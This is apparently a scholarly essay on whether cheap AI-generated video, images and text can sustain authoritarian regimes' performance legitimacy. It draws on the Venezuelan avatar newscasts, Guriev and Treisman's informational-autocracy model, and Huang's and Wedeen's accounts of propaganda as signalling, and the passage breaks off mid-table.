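# Can cheap synthetic media sustain performance legitimacy for authoritarian regimes?

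## Performance legitimacy, propaganda and synthetic media

In the early 2000s, the government of Turkmenistan presented the country as the only one in the world that gave its people free water and electricity. It also rationed both, so households could not count on having either. *Identity, procedures and performance* (von Soest and Grauvogel, 2017) cites the claim as a boast made despite a poor record. The claim is a fabricated achievement, meaning a success credited to a regime when it did not happen or belongs to someone else.

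A government has performance legitimacy when people accept its right to rule because they think it delivers things such as growth, security, roads or national standing. Many authoritarian governments justify their rule this way. Synthetic media, meaning video, images, audio or text made wholly or largely by AI, now allow a ministry, a loyal supporter or a stranger seeking advertising money to show a new railway that was never built or a grateful crowd that never gathered. Can cheap synthetic media sustain the belief that a government delivers, and if so, for how long and among whom?

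### What rulers claim

Legitimacy here refers to what people believe about a government, not whether it deserves to rule. Von Soest and Grauvogel follow the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset in defining it as a political system's capacity to create and maintain the belief that its institutions are the right ones for the society. They distinguish this from claims to legitimacy, which are the reasons rulers themselves offer. Propaganda makes such claims, but showing that people accept them requires separate evidence.

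Rulers' usual claims to legitimacy fall into three groups. Identity claims appeal to a founding story such as a liberation war, an ideology (including nationalism and religion), or the ruler's extraordinary personal qualities. Procedural claims appeal to elections or an orderly succession. Performance claims appeal to material welfare, public services, stability and safety. Von Soest and Grauvogel count performance claims whether or not they reflect any real improvement. They also add a fourth kind, based on the country's role abroad, which rulers stress least.

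The two researchers asked country experts to score, from zero to five, how heavily non-democratic governments in 98 countries relied on each claim between 1991 and 2010. Procedure averaged 3.46, performance 3.36 and the founding story 3.01. Performance scored high almost everywhere, including 3.48 in closed regimes, which hold no real national elections for the top office, and 3.71 in regimes where the incumbent wins elections by a landslide. The data end well before generative AI, and the experts scored only what governments claimed.

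Performance claims are usually easier to disprove than identity claims, such as the story of a founding hero, because people can check them against daily life. Anyone with a dry tap can tell that a promise of free water has been broken. El-Menshawy's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* observes that relying on economic development makes personalist autocracies, those built around one leader, especially vulnerable when the economy fails. A review by Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, likewise concludes that propaganda loses its persuasive power when it contradicts people's experience.

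However, people can check some claims more easily than others. They know the price of bread in their own market, but few can inspect a dam in a distant province, a victory over insurgents near the border, or their president's reputation in foreign capitals. A government must also persuade people both that the good thing happened and that the government brought it about. In practice, the groups overlap. A cult of personality often consists of achievements credited to one man, as in the AI-made videos of Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré. Olaigbe (2026) writes in *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* that his image has almost nothing to do with his record.

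### Hard and soft propaganda

Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* defines government propaganda as inaccurate, exaggerated or fabricated information or rhetoric that favours a regime or disfavours its opponents. Hard propaganda is crude and heavy-handed, such as wooden slogans, extravagant poems to the leader and newspapers in impenetrable official prose. Few people are expected to believe it, and one explanation for its survival is that it shows the state's strength, since only a strong state can force it on everybody. Soft propaganda is subtler and meant to be believed or at least enjoyed, such as a credible-looking news item or a good television drama.

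Huang admits that there is no precise line between hard and soft propaganda, because one audience may accept what another finds heavy-handed. Zhang and Liu, in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, examined seven million posts from 96 state-owned media accounts in China between 2009 and 2023 and found a sharp rise in soft propaganda. Lu (2026), in *Soft propaganda*, distinguishes apolitical entertainment, which wins attention and loyalty for the outlet, from entertainment that carries a pro-regime message.

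Soft propaganda can change people's feelings without changing how they judge government performance. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed real nationalist videos to more than 6,800 people in China. Anger and hostility towards foreigners rose, and the hostility lasted up to a week, but opinions of how well the government performed did not change. The videos dealt with foreign violations of China's sovereignty, so the study does not directly test synthetic media showing invented roads and harvests, but it gives reason not to take an emotional response to propaganda as a sign of satisfaction with the government.

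### What synthetic media changes

The simplest change is in price. Google's Veo 2, a model that turns written descriptions into video, cost $0.50 a second, or $30 a minute, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. Google later cut the price of its successor, Veo 3, from $0.75 to $0.40 a second, and that of a faster version from $0.40 to $0.15, according to the trade article *Google Cuts Veo 3 Video AI Pricing, Adds Vertical and 1080p Support*. At those 2025 rates, a minute of video cost $24 with the full model and $9 with the fast one. These prices cover a single attempt. Makers discard attempts, and somebody still has to write, edit and post the result, but a schoolteacher could afford these sums for a hobby, and a government ministry could do so easily.

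Text costs less still, and its makers need no company's permission. For *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), researchers ran small language models on ordinary hardware and had them write in the voices of invented people with set political views. The voices stayed consistent enough for a sustained campaign. Commercial providers can detect and block such use on their own servers, which they cannot do when the model sits on someone's desk. (The same consistency may help investigators to spot the accounts.)

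The other changes concern volume, language and authorship. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue that generative AI outdoes older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed. They illustrate the volume with a commercial example, the 3,000 "local" stories that News Corp Australia was producing with AI each week. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied how people use the tools in politics by interviewing 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They report that small teams could now work in languages they did not speak, and that operators who once wrote text had moved into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace. Software also reworded the same message hundreds of ways, so that a paid campaign no longer looked like one.

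Daepp and colleagues list five kinds of producer: states, political campaigns, troll groups, influencers, and content farms, which build audiences to sell advertising or the audience itself. Content farms matter a good deal for performance legitimacy because they can now produce glorifying content, material that praises a leader or regime, in quantity without any official ordering it. Fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation restrained the Indian influencers, but it does little to restrain an anonymous account run from another country.

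Cheap production does not bring viewers, however. Talgatova cites an argument that mass persuasion is hard with any technology and that people already have more to watch and read than they can take in, so more content, even good fakes, adds little. The argument comes from work on democracies and may not hold where the state has shut the independent newspapers.

Daepp and colleagues also sort AI-made portrayals of politicians by whether the maker lets the use of AI show and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks the politician.

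| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | "Auth fake": a candidate approves an AI dubbing of a speech into other languages |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": a comic film scene with opponents' faces swapped in | "Deepfake": a doctored speech with a damaging remark added |

Glorifying content is in the top row of the scheme. Obvious fakes of this kind may still work when viewers recognize them as fake. One Indian consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, made images cartoonish on purpose, and said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". He was giving an opinion of his own product, and the study did not measure the effect on viewers. Hidden fakes that glorify fit the scheme less well. An auth fake has the consent of the person it portrays, whereas a realistic video of a nonexistent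 hospital, posted by a stranger, has nobody's consent and attacks no one. Daepp and colleagues based their categories on candidates in two democracies, and a fabricated achievement falls somewhere between their auth fake and their deepfake.

### The Venezuelan presenters of 2023

In an early case, in February 2023, a YouTube channel called House of News carried bulletins about Venezuela in American English. One presenter, Noah, said the economy was not "really destroyed" and pointed to hotels and beaches full for Carnival. Another, Daren, said a baseball tournament in Caracas had taken in $10 million from tickets and $7 million from food, according to El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023). Both presenters are avatars from Synthesia, a London company whose software makes a lifelike presenter read out any script a customer types. Vice put the price at $30 a month, and The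 Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) put the production time at ten minutes or less. The state broadcaster, VTV, showed the videos on air.

Some of what the bulletins reported was plausible. The beaches may well have been crowded, and the economy did show signs of modest improvement that year, though annual inflation was about 350 per cent and more than seven million people had left the country since 2015. But no official figures existed for the baseball takings, according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), so viewers could not check the bulletins' numbers.

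It is less certain who was behind the channel than the first headlines implied. The Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News called it a state-sponsored campaign. The security firm Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) traced it to its probable operator, a marketing specialist with links to companies that had worked for the government. Nisos did not tie the channel directly to the government, which denied a connection. President Nicolás Maduro joked that it was "popular intelligence", not the artificial kind. The evidence would fit a sympathetic contractor or a freelance admirer about as well as an order from the ministry.

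The effect is just as unclear. The videos drew hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, partly through paid advertising, before YouTube suspended the channel in March. Nisos judged that the effort had no significant influence, but nobody seems to have asked Venezuelan viewers what they thought of it. María Virginia Marín, who heads the monitoring group ProBox, suggested that when a seemingly foreign reporter describes prosperity you cannot see, you may wonder whether it exists and "you're just outside of it". If Marín is right, people with empty refrigerators may still believe the propaganda and blame their own bad luck.

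The Venezuelan government's critics also used AI avatars. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, independent journalists had two avatars, "La Chama" and "El Pana", read their verified reports so that no human presenter risked arrest (Global Voices, *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression*, 2024).

### How researchers measure the effect

View counts cannot show whether propaganda changes minds, because people who watch praise of a leader may already have admired the leader. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to groups that see different material, then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the material.

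Huang's 2016 study is a clear model for testing the effects of propaganda. It recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing site and first asked about their political interest and national pride. One group then read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, with a photograph. A second read a ferocious state-media attack on an outspoken property tycoon, and a third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers liked the state's New Year gala. A control group read no propaganda. Everyone then rated the country and the government. The design has some ordinary weaknesses. The sample was younger and better educated than the population, and reading one message in a questionnaire is very different from watching state television for years. Some respondents had surely seen the messages before, which Huang thinks made the measured effects too small.

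In dictatorships, people who fear the authorities may also hide their real opinions, which is known as preference falsification. El-Menshawy notes that surveillance leads respondents to censor themselves. If every group distorts its answers by the same amount, the distortion cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from another's. It does not cancel out if the material itself frightens people. Respondents who have just watched repeated praise for the president may report more approval out of prudence, and researchers who simply compared the averages would mistake that for persuasion. Huang hosted the questionnaire on a server in the United States, kept it anonymous, and asked about protest using a familiar Chinese code word, "collective walk".

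In a list experiment, researchers measure support for a sensitive opinion without asking about it directly. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I support the president". If the first half average 1.6 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 per cent support the president, without anyone having to state their view. The method assumes that the added statement does not change how people respond to the other three, and that they count honestly. Anyone who agrees with all four reveals their support, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

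Hiding individual answers makes estimates less precise. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question on 60 per cent support has a standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, of about 1.5 percentage points; for the list version above it is nearly six. To learn whether a video changes hidden support, researchers must run the list both among people who saw the video and among people who did not, which raises the standard error to about twelve points for the same 1,000 respondents. A study of that size would usually miss a five-point change in support. Small studies that find "no effect" on private opinion in an autocracy are therefore weak evidence that there was none. Direct questions are far more precise, but they may measure respondents' caution rather than their support.

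### Three views

Scholars and observers have offered three accounts of how cheap glorifying content affects a regime. The first is that it wins support because enough people believe the claimed achievements or enjoy seeing their side praised. The second is that filling every screen with praise shows who is in charge and discourages opposition, even if few people believe it. The third, more sceptical account is that people soon stop treating praise as evidence when anyone can make it for a few dollars, and may come to doubt the government's real achievements too.

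## The case that fabricated achievements win support

A fabricated achievement could win support by convincing people that their ruler governs better than he does. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman have worked out how such persuasion might keep a bad ruler in office. A fabricated achievement could also please people who already admire the ruler, even if they learn nothing from it. Anton Shirikov, a political scientist who studies Russia, argues that propaganda mostly serves people who already agree with it.

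### Persuading people who cannot check

Informational autocracy is rule that rests mainly on convincing the public that the leader is competent. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) contrast it with the dictatorships of Hitler and Stalin, which terrorized people and tried to remake their values. Informational autocrats want high approval ratings, and their speeches focus on the economy and public services, much as democratic politicians' speeches do. Examples include Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Vladimir Putin's Russia, though Guriev and Treisman wrote before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also found that, among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62 per cent of those who took power in the 1980s averaged more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s.

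*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models this idea mathematically. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. He and a small "informed elite" know which, but ordinary citizens do not. The elite can warn them through independent media. Citizens want to keep a competent ruler because he is more likely to bring good years, and they can overthrow an incompetent one, though doing so would hurt them somewhat. But luck also affects the economy, so either kind of ruler can have a good or bad year.

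Each year the ruler divides up the country's income:

*Y = C + P + X + R*

Here *Y* is total income and *C* is what citizens consume, including public services. The ruler spends the rest on propaganda (*P*), censorship (*X*) and co-optation (*R*), meaning rewards that buy the elite's silence. Citizens see only their own living standards, whether the propaganda looks convincing, and any criticism that gets past the censor. If the propaganda is unconvincing or criticism gets through, they know that the ruler is incompetent, and they revolt.

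Guriev and Treisman explain why people might believe a ruler who has every reason to lie. In their model, a competent ruler can show his competence without spending anything, so he leaves all the income to his citizens. An incompetent ruler has to pay to appear competent, and he can afford to only in a good year. He keeps living standards at the level of a bad year and spends the difference on propaganda and silencing critics, so the public sees what looks like a competent ruler who had bad luck. Because faking costs money and sometimes fails, convincing praise is still some evidence of competence. In an extension of the model, the ruler can also pay for police to make revolt harder, but he does so only when his other tools can no longer keep him in office.

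### What happens when propaganda gets cheaper

Guriev and Treisman discuss cheaper propaganda only briefly, and conclude only that it makes a ruler more likely to censor his critics than to pay them. More propaganda convinces the public, so a warning from the elite matters more, and the elite charge more for keeping quiet.

Their formulas lead further, though the steps from here on are not theirs. Suppose an incompetent ruler pays his critics instead of censoring them. If a campaign that is certain to convince people costs *F*, then a campaign with a chance *p* of convincing them costs *p* times *F*. The price of silence also rises in proportion to *p*, because a warning changes nothing if the propaganda was going to fail anyway. Call that price *S* when the propaganda is certain to work. With a budget of *B*, the ruler's chance of success is then:

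*p = B / (F + S)*

When *F* falls, *p* rises, so cheaper propaganda helps a bad ruler survive the year. Its effect on his reputation is less obvious. Suppose a good year brings in $3 billion more than a bad one, *S* is $1 billion, and half of all rulers are competent. Competent rulers have good years 80 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 40 per cent. Citizens tolerate a ruler until they think the chance that he is competent has dropped below 40 per cent.

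| Cost of fully convincing propaganda | Chance that an incompetent ruler succeeds in a good year | Public's estimate that the ruler is competent, after a poor year with convincing praise and no criticism |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 25% | 67% |
| $5 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $4 billion | 60% | 45% |
| $3 billion | 75% | 40% |

When propaganda costs $11 billion, few incompetent rulers manage to fake success, so convincing praise raises the public's estimate of the chance that their ruler is competent from 50 to 67 per cent, even when living standards are poor. Guriev and Treisman also stress that an incompetent ruler who survives can gain a reputation for competence. At $4 billion, he is more likely to survive any one year, but his reputation slips each year he does, and the public would overthrow him in the third such year. Below $3 billion, a ruler who relies on buying silence cannot get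 the public to believe his propaganda.

Guriev and Treisman reach the same turning point by a different argument. When good and bad years differ greatly, citizens know that a bad ruler could have diverted a lot of money into propaganda, so they discount what they hear. This rational discounting is central to the sceptical view of synthetic media.

However, the table's figures depend on citizens knowing what propaganda costs. If AI cuts the cost from $11 billion to $3 billion and few people outside the ministry realize it, the ruler succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the public still raises its estimate of him to 67 per cent. On this reasoning, fabricated achievements win the most support soon after the tools arrive, among people who have seen little of what the tools can do.

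*F* also includes the cost of getting people to believe the propaganda, which is much higher than the cost of making a video. In a later draft, Guriev and Treisman report that Fujimori's government paid Peru's main television channels more than $36 million a year to skew their coverage. At $9 a minute, that sum would now buy more than seven years of continuous AI video. But Fujimori was paying for channels that Peruvians already watched, and for their silence about his failures, and AI makes neither of those cheap. The model also leaves out propaganda made by volunteers or content farms at no cost to the ruler, who does not have to cut living standards to fund it.

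The model also works better in some countries than others. In *Information Autocrats*, a short summary of their work, Guriev and Treisman (2019) say that highly modern countries generally have too many informed people for manipulation to succeed, while in poor countries repression remains the cheaper tool. Cheap synthetic media might make manipulation worthwhile for a poor government that could never have afforded Fujimori's bribes. Guriev and Treisman do not consider this possibility, which would matter for military governments like those of Burkina Faso and Mali.

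### Pleasing people who already agree

In Guriev and Treisman's model, the general public is a single audience with no prior loyalties. Shirikov's *Rethinking Propaganda* (2022) starts from the fact that some autocrats are popular. Putin, for example, had wide support from 2000, when the state's control of the media was still fairly weak. Such a ruler gains more from keeping his supporters than from winning over sceptics. State media help him by affirmation, telling supporters what they already want to hear, such as that their country is great and its enemies are to blame for its troubles. Affirmation gives supporters comfort and pride, and they come to trust the outlets that provide it.

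If Shirikov is right, a video can keep people loyal without informing them. A man who already thinks the president has revived farming learns nothing from a clip of new tractors, but he may enjoy it and feel that he picked the right side. Shirikov also argues that state media cannot please both supporters and critics when their views are far apart. Admitting a government failure makes a channel seem more accurate to critics but less accurate to supporters.

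Shirikov tested the account in Russia in 2019 and 2020, using headlines rather than AI video. His largest study was an online quiz that asked about 15,600 people to spot false news, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe stories that favoured Russia or disparaged the West and Ukraine, and 18 points less likely to believe stories critical of Russia. Shirikov also randomly attributed each story to a state outlet or an independent one. Supporters were two to three points more likely to believe the same story when it carried a state outlet's name. Among the strongest supporters, the state outlet's name gave no such advantage to critical stories, although Shirikov calls this evidence "not definitive".

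A separate survey of 2,100 Russians suggests that Putin's supporters are not simply naive. Among them, 58 per cent admitted that Channel One, the main state television station, was not independent of the authorities, but 89 per cent of those who admitted this still thought its coverage was mostly accurate. Nearly 60 per cent of supporters knew of independent news organizations, which were easy to reach online at the time, but very few trusted them. Even among supporters who said that Channel One often published false information, only 6.6 per cent trusted any independent outlet. *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (Shirikov and Syunyaev, 2024) found that many Russians still genuinely trusted state outlets in the third year of the war.

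One headline in the quiz credited Putin with a fabricated achievement, claiming that Pope Francis had given him a rare peace medal. Only 23 per cent of Putin's supporters believed it, whereas 73 per cent believed a false story that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife". Shirikov argues that the California story touched deeply held beliefs about the West and the medal story did not. Supporters may also have found the medal story harder to believe for ordinary reasons, and two headlines cannot settle which explanation is right. Either way, a story does not win over supporters just by flattering their leader. Supporters were also more receptive to attacks on the West than to other kinds of pro-Russian story, so invented hospitals and railways may be less persuasive than those attacks.

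Shirikov's studies do not show that affirming propaganda stops supporters from drifting away. He measured which stories supporters believed and which outlets they trusted, but he did not compare supporters who watched such propaganda for a year with similar people who went without it. Supporters may also watch state media for other reasons. In *Choosing Propaganda* (2022), a doctoral thesis on Russian news audiences, Ashley Blum found that most Russians were aware to some degree of state media's bias but still valued these outlets, partly because they thought the outlets had better access to information. If Blum is right, many viewers want news and put up with the slant, so they might have little use for a channel full of AI-made triumphs.

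### Supporters who do the work themselves

Schmidt-Feuerheerd, in *The Pandemic Was a Global Exam, and Our Country Came in First*, argues that claims to legitimacy work better when the government, the media and ordinary supporters produce them together than when officials hand out talking points. During COVID-19, the Saudi government mostly published infection figures and explained its rules, and it avoided comparing itself with other countries. Newspaper columnists and television presenters made the comparisons. At first many admired China's strictness, but by late 2020 they were praising a distinctive "Saudi way", less harsh than China's and less feeble than the West's. Supporters on Twitter retold the story through their own lives. A doctor in the north said that such a response would have been impossible five or six years earlier, and an entrepreneur in Jeddah remembered envying Britain's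 freedom until Britain locked down again.

In this account, the supporters use a successful policy to argue for the whole system of government. They turn trust in a health ministry that handled one emergency well into a belief that monarchy suits Saudis better than democracy does. They are persuasive because they use everyday language and sometimes criticize ministers, which makes their praise look freely given.

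Cheap tools make this kind of help easier to give. A supporter who could once only write a post can now make a film of the national triumph. The government does not have to pay for the film and can disown it if it causes embarrassment. Schmidt-Feuerheerd did not study AI, however, and he argues that successful legitimation needs a policy that fits people's experience, not a "merely propagandistic" story. The Saudi response was real, and polling showed public trust in healthcare provision rising by 21 points to 67 per cent between 2018 and 2020. AI-generated pictures cannot replace experiences such as a smooth vaccination appointment.

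His evidence also has limits, several of which he acknowledges. He interviewed more than 90 people, about 50 of them pro-government nationalists active on Twitter. The sample leaned towards men in Riyadh and was more nationalistic than the population. He had no comparison case in which a government told a similar story without such help, so the claim that joint production works better is a plausible reading of one success.

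### Who should change their minds

These accounts make different predictions about a video of a dam that does not exist. If Guriev and Treisman are right, the people who know least about how the country is run are the ones who should come to see the ruler as more competent. Survey experiments in China with false claims of national success come close to testing this. Guriev and Treisman also found some indirect support in the Gallup World Poll. Highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their government and more aware of censorship than other people, while in democracies the highly educated are more likely to approve of their government. But educated people may dislike autocrats for reasons unrelated to what they know about the ruler's competence.

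If Shirikov is right, the video should convert almost no critics and may harden their opposition. Its benefit would come later, when supporters stay loyal through a bad harvest or a lost battle. A typical survey experiment, which asks about approval minutes after showing a clip, would probably miss that benefit because strong supporters already give nearly the highest rating. Schmidt-Feuerheerd's argument may be a reason to study a different group, patriotic people who are less committed than the activists they follow.

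Exposing a video as fake should do the most damage when people rely on it for information. A viewer who learns that the dam in the video does not exist loses the reason to think well of the ruler, and may conclude that only an incompetent ruler would need to invent one. Guriev and Treisman similarly argue that the public can tell a ruler is bad if it sees him repress the elite. The damage may be smaller when someone outside the regime made the video, since the ruler can deny any part in it. Exposure should also matter less to people who watch for comfort, and some viewers in West Africa share videos they know to be fake. But the regime supporters Shirikov studied did care about accuracy. Most of those who saw that Channel One was biased still thought its reports were mostly true, and learning that a whole class of pictures is fake might trouble them more than bias does.

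The accounts also differ on the role of entertainment. In the informational account, a catchy song about the president gives viewers no evidence about the economy, so it is useful only for attracting people who might then see something more persuasive. In Shirikov's account, enjoyment may be most of the point for supporters, and it also gives them a reason to share a clip. Under joint production, funny or stirring videos should therefore do better than realistic ones. If the most shared glorifying videos were obvious fantasies, that would count against the informational account and in favour of Shirikov's.

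### Przeworski's objection

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who has lived under authoritarian rule, argues in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) that models of autocracy leave out rulers' efforts to deliver what people want and are often too abstract to yield testable predictions. He singles out Guriev and Treisman for considering only information about performance and never performance itself. He notes that average Chinese incomes have risen sixfold since 1978, and that peasants who now live in well-kept city flats in Chongqing do not need propaganda to know that they are better off.

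The complaint is partly unfair, because citizens in the model do see their own living standards, and the ruler pays for propaganda out of them. But he is right that the ruler in the model cannot make a good year more likely. The model therefore omits a real government's choice between building a clinic and faking one, and cheap synthetic media make faking more tempting. The Chongqing example is less informative about dams and victories that people cannot inspect, where a fabrication could most easily succeed.

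Przeworski's charge of abstraction is strongest against the numbers. Nobody can measure how much a fully convincing campaign costs or what share of possible rulers is competent, so nobody can place a real country in a table like the one above. The direction of the effects is easier to check, because researchers can test whether a fabricated achievement raises ratings of competence, whether it does so mainly among poorly informed people, and whether the gain disappears after exposure. Shirikov has shown that at least some of the affirmation account can be tested too.

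Support is hard to measure for reasons beyond those in the model. Przeworski retells a Polish joke in which a party secretary lectures on American imperialism, then asks the silent Comrade Kowalski whether he has an opinion. Kowalski replies that he has one but does not know whether he agrees with it. Przeworski thinks people who repeat official opinions for years may no longer know what they believe, in which case even a perfectly anonymous survey would not reveal it. Researchers can get around some of this by comparing randomly assigned groups. They can also ask safer factual questions, such as whether a railway has opened, instead of whether the president should stay.

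Przeworski also knows of no evidence that manipulating information has ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen. He suspects that it does little more than spare a failing government some embarrassment and flatter a successful one. This should limit claims about how much AI-made propaganda can do, but the absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems. Identifying one would require knowing what would have happened without the propaganda, and Przeworski himself says that nobody can verify such claims.

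His most useful point for judging synthetic media is that support may depend on what people think the alternatives are, as well as on what they think of the government. He writes that most people in communist Poland opposed the regime, but nobody believed it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. Their low opinion of the government began to matter only when it became clear that Soviet troops would not or could not intervene.

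## The case that glorifying content works by showing power

A ruler without a foreign army behind him can still try to convince people that his regime is too strong to challenge. If he succeeds, it may matter little whether they believe the praise he broadcasts.

The historian Paul Veyne made a similar argument about monuments, which the political scientist Xavier Márquez retells in his blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (Abandoned Footnotes, 2015). Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes from the conquest of Dacia, and nobody on the ground can make out much above the first two spirals. Romans could not have learned about the war from it, but they could see that the emperor was able to put up thirty metres of carving that nobody would read. Veyne thought the same of street loudspeakers in authoritarian countries, which "count more for their omnipresence than for what they broadcast".

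### Acting "as if" in Syria

Hafiz al-Asad ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000. Official praise described him as the nation's "father", a "gallant knight" and its "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen writes in *Ambiguities of Domination* that most Syrians did not believe these claims, and neither did the people who wrote them.

*Ambiguities after Asad* (Wedeen, 2000) argues that Syria, a poor country, spent money on glorifying Hafez al-Asad because the regime wanted obedience and could get it without belief. The essay dates from the weeks after his death. Syrians had to act "as if" they revered the president. They held up placards that together formed his face, signed oaths in blood and put his picture in their shop windows. People who watched their neighbours do these things could not tell who was pretending, so each doubter felt alone.

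Wedeen argues that the sillier the required performance, the more clearly it showed that the regime could make most people obey most of the time. Someone who repeats a plausible compliment may simply agree with it, but someone who praises a career officer's skill as a pharmacist is almost certainly doing as he is told.

The cult also followed real violence. Posters of Asad appeared from 1970, but Wedeen dates the spread of flagrantly false rhetoric into ordinary life to the years after the regime crushed the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982 and Asad's brother Rif'at tried to seize power in 1984. In the 1990s the regime imprisoned and tortured fewer people and relied more on the cult. Syrians who walked past the posters knew what had happened at Hama. A new government with no such record could print as many posters but frighten far fewer people.

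Wedeen's account of jokes is harder to test. When Syrians laughed together at a forbidden story, they learned that others disbelieved too, which weakened the cult. But she also thinks their shared knowledge that they obeyed unwillingly could strengthen it, since people who mock in private and comply in public are still complying. If laughter can have either effect, researchers can't judge whether the cult is working by counting jokes.

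Wedeen doubted that the internet, in which Asad's son and successor, Bashar, was known to be interested, would end the politics of "as if", because that politics shapes how people act, not what they know. The same could be true of AI. But a Syrian shopkeeper had to hang the portrait himself, whereas someone who scrolls past an AI-made tribute on a phone has not performed anything.

### Huang's signalling theory

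Haifeng Huang, whose experiment with the Xi Jinping poem appears above, set out the theory in a 2015 paper also called *Propaganda as Signaling*. He treats heavy-handed propaganda as a costly signal that reveals strength because a weak actor could not afford it. China's main television news, Xinwen Lianbo, is stilted and widely mocked, but the state still airs it every evening at seven. Henderson, in *The True Purpose of Propaganda*, quotes Huang's argument that propaganda "may sometimes need to be dull and unpersuasive" so that viewers recognize it as propaganda. Huang compares it to election advertising in democracies, which seldom changes minds but lets a campaign spend money conspicuously.

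Huang tested the idea on students at a Chinese university, who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0 per cent said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. He measured how much of the content each student could recall, and compared students with similar academic standing, family income and party membership. Those who remembered more were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to join in dissent, but they were no more satisfied with it.

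Márquez likes the theory, but on Abandoned Footnotes he wondered whether students who remember more might simply be better judges of how strong the government is. A commenter signing as "HF", probably Huang, replied that students of similar ability had absorbed different amounts largely at random. Temperament could still explain the result, since cautious students may both learn the required answers and stay away from protests, even if the courses taught them nothing about the state. The experiment with the Xi poem avoids this problem by assigning the material at random, and there too Huang found that hard propaganda made people less willing to protest while worsening their opinion of the regime.

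### When rulers choose absurdity

Some autocrats try to make the praise they publish believable, and others do not. To find out why, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter analyzed nearly eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries and six languages for their book *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023). Their 2018 essay in the Comparative Politics Newsletter explains the main measure. A computer finds each mention of the ruler or ruling party, takes the ten words on either side, and subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. For scale, they compare the result with the gap between Fox News' coverage of Republicans and its coverage of Democrats.

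In *The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda*, a chapter of the book, Carter and Carter (2023) report that where rulers face elections they could plausibly lose, state newspapers cover the regime about as favourably as Fox News covers Republicans. Where rulers face no such constraint, coverage is roughly four times more positive. Rulers who need votes need believable newspapers, so their editors occasionally admit to an economic crisis or a policy failure, which the Carters call "honest propaganda". Rulers who can rely on force don't need believable newspapers, and their coverage can include claims like the *People's Daily*'s in 2017 that Xi's contributions to diplomacy had "transcended 300 years of Western theory on foreign affairs".

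The Carters also argue that absurd praise signals power because it alienates people, which only a ruler who can do without their support can risk. On this account, the signal's strength comes from the support the ruler gives up rather than the money spent on propaganda.

*Propaganda in Autocracies* has weaker evidence that elections cause the difference than it has for the pattern itself. It cites Gabon, where President Omar Bongo allowed opposition parties and independent newspapers in 1990 and the state newspaper toned down its praise at about the same time. Huang (2024), in a review of the book, replies that strikers and student protesters controlled the streets by then and France was pressing for reform. Bongo had already been weakened, which may explain both the elections and the milder newspaper. This objection is consistent with the signalling theory, which predicts that a weakened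 ruler will give up displays he can no longer sustain.

According to CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford, the Carters found no sign in a list experiment in China that propaganda had changed people's beliefs, but they did find that it could frighten people into being less inclined to protest. The first finding is weaker, because list experiments easily miss modest changes. The Carters also report that more flattering coverage is associated with fewer protests the next day. Huang is surprised that the drop would come so quickly. He also questions a related result about the *Workers' Daily*, a Chinese newspaper whose social media posts often draw no comments. A display can't frighten people who haven't seen it, and most cheap videos will also go unwatched.

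The Carters reason that absurd praise shows power only if everyone knows it is absurd, and that most people know too little about foreign countries to judge. They therefore expected dictatorships of both kinds to cover foreign news in similar ways, and found some support for this. The same reasoning applies to fabricated achievements, such as an AI-made video of a distant dam. A viewer who believes the video thinks better of the government's engineers, but does not see a government bold enough to lie to him openly. So realistic fakes suit a regime that wants people to believe in its achievements, while a regime that wants to display power would do better with praise that nobody could mistake for news.

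### What happens when the display gets cheap

Huang describes hard propaganda as a "separating equilibrium", a game theory term for a situation in which strong and weak players behave differently, so onlookers can tell them apart. As an invented example, suppose that being thought strong is worth 10 to any regime, and that filling the country's screens with praise costs a strong regime 4 and a weak one 15. Then suppose AI cuts those costs to 1 and 3.

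| Cost of the display | Strong regime | Weak regime | What people learn from a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for the strong, 15 for the weak | 10 − 4 = 6, so it displays | 10 − 15 = −5, so it stays quiet | The regime is strong |
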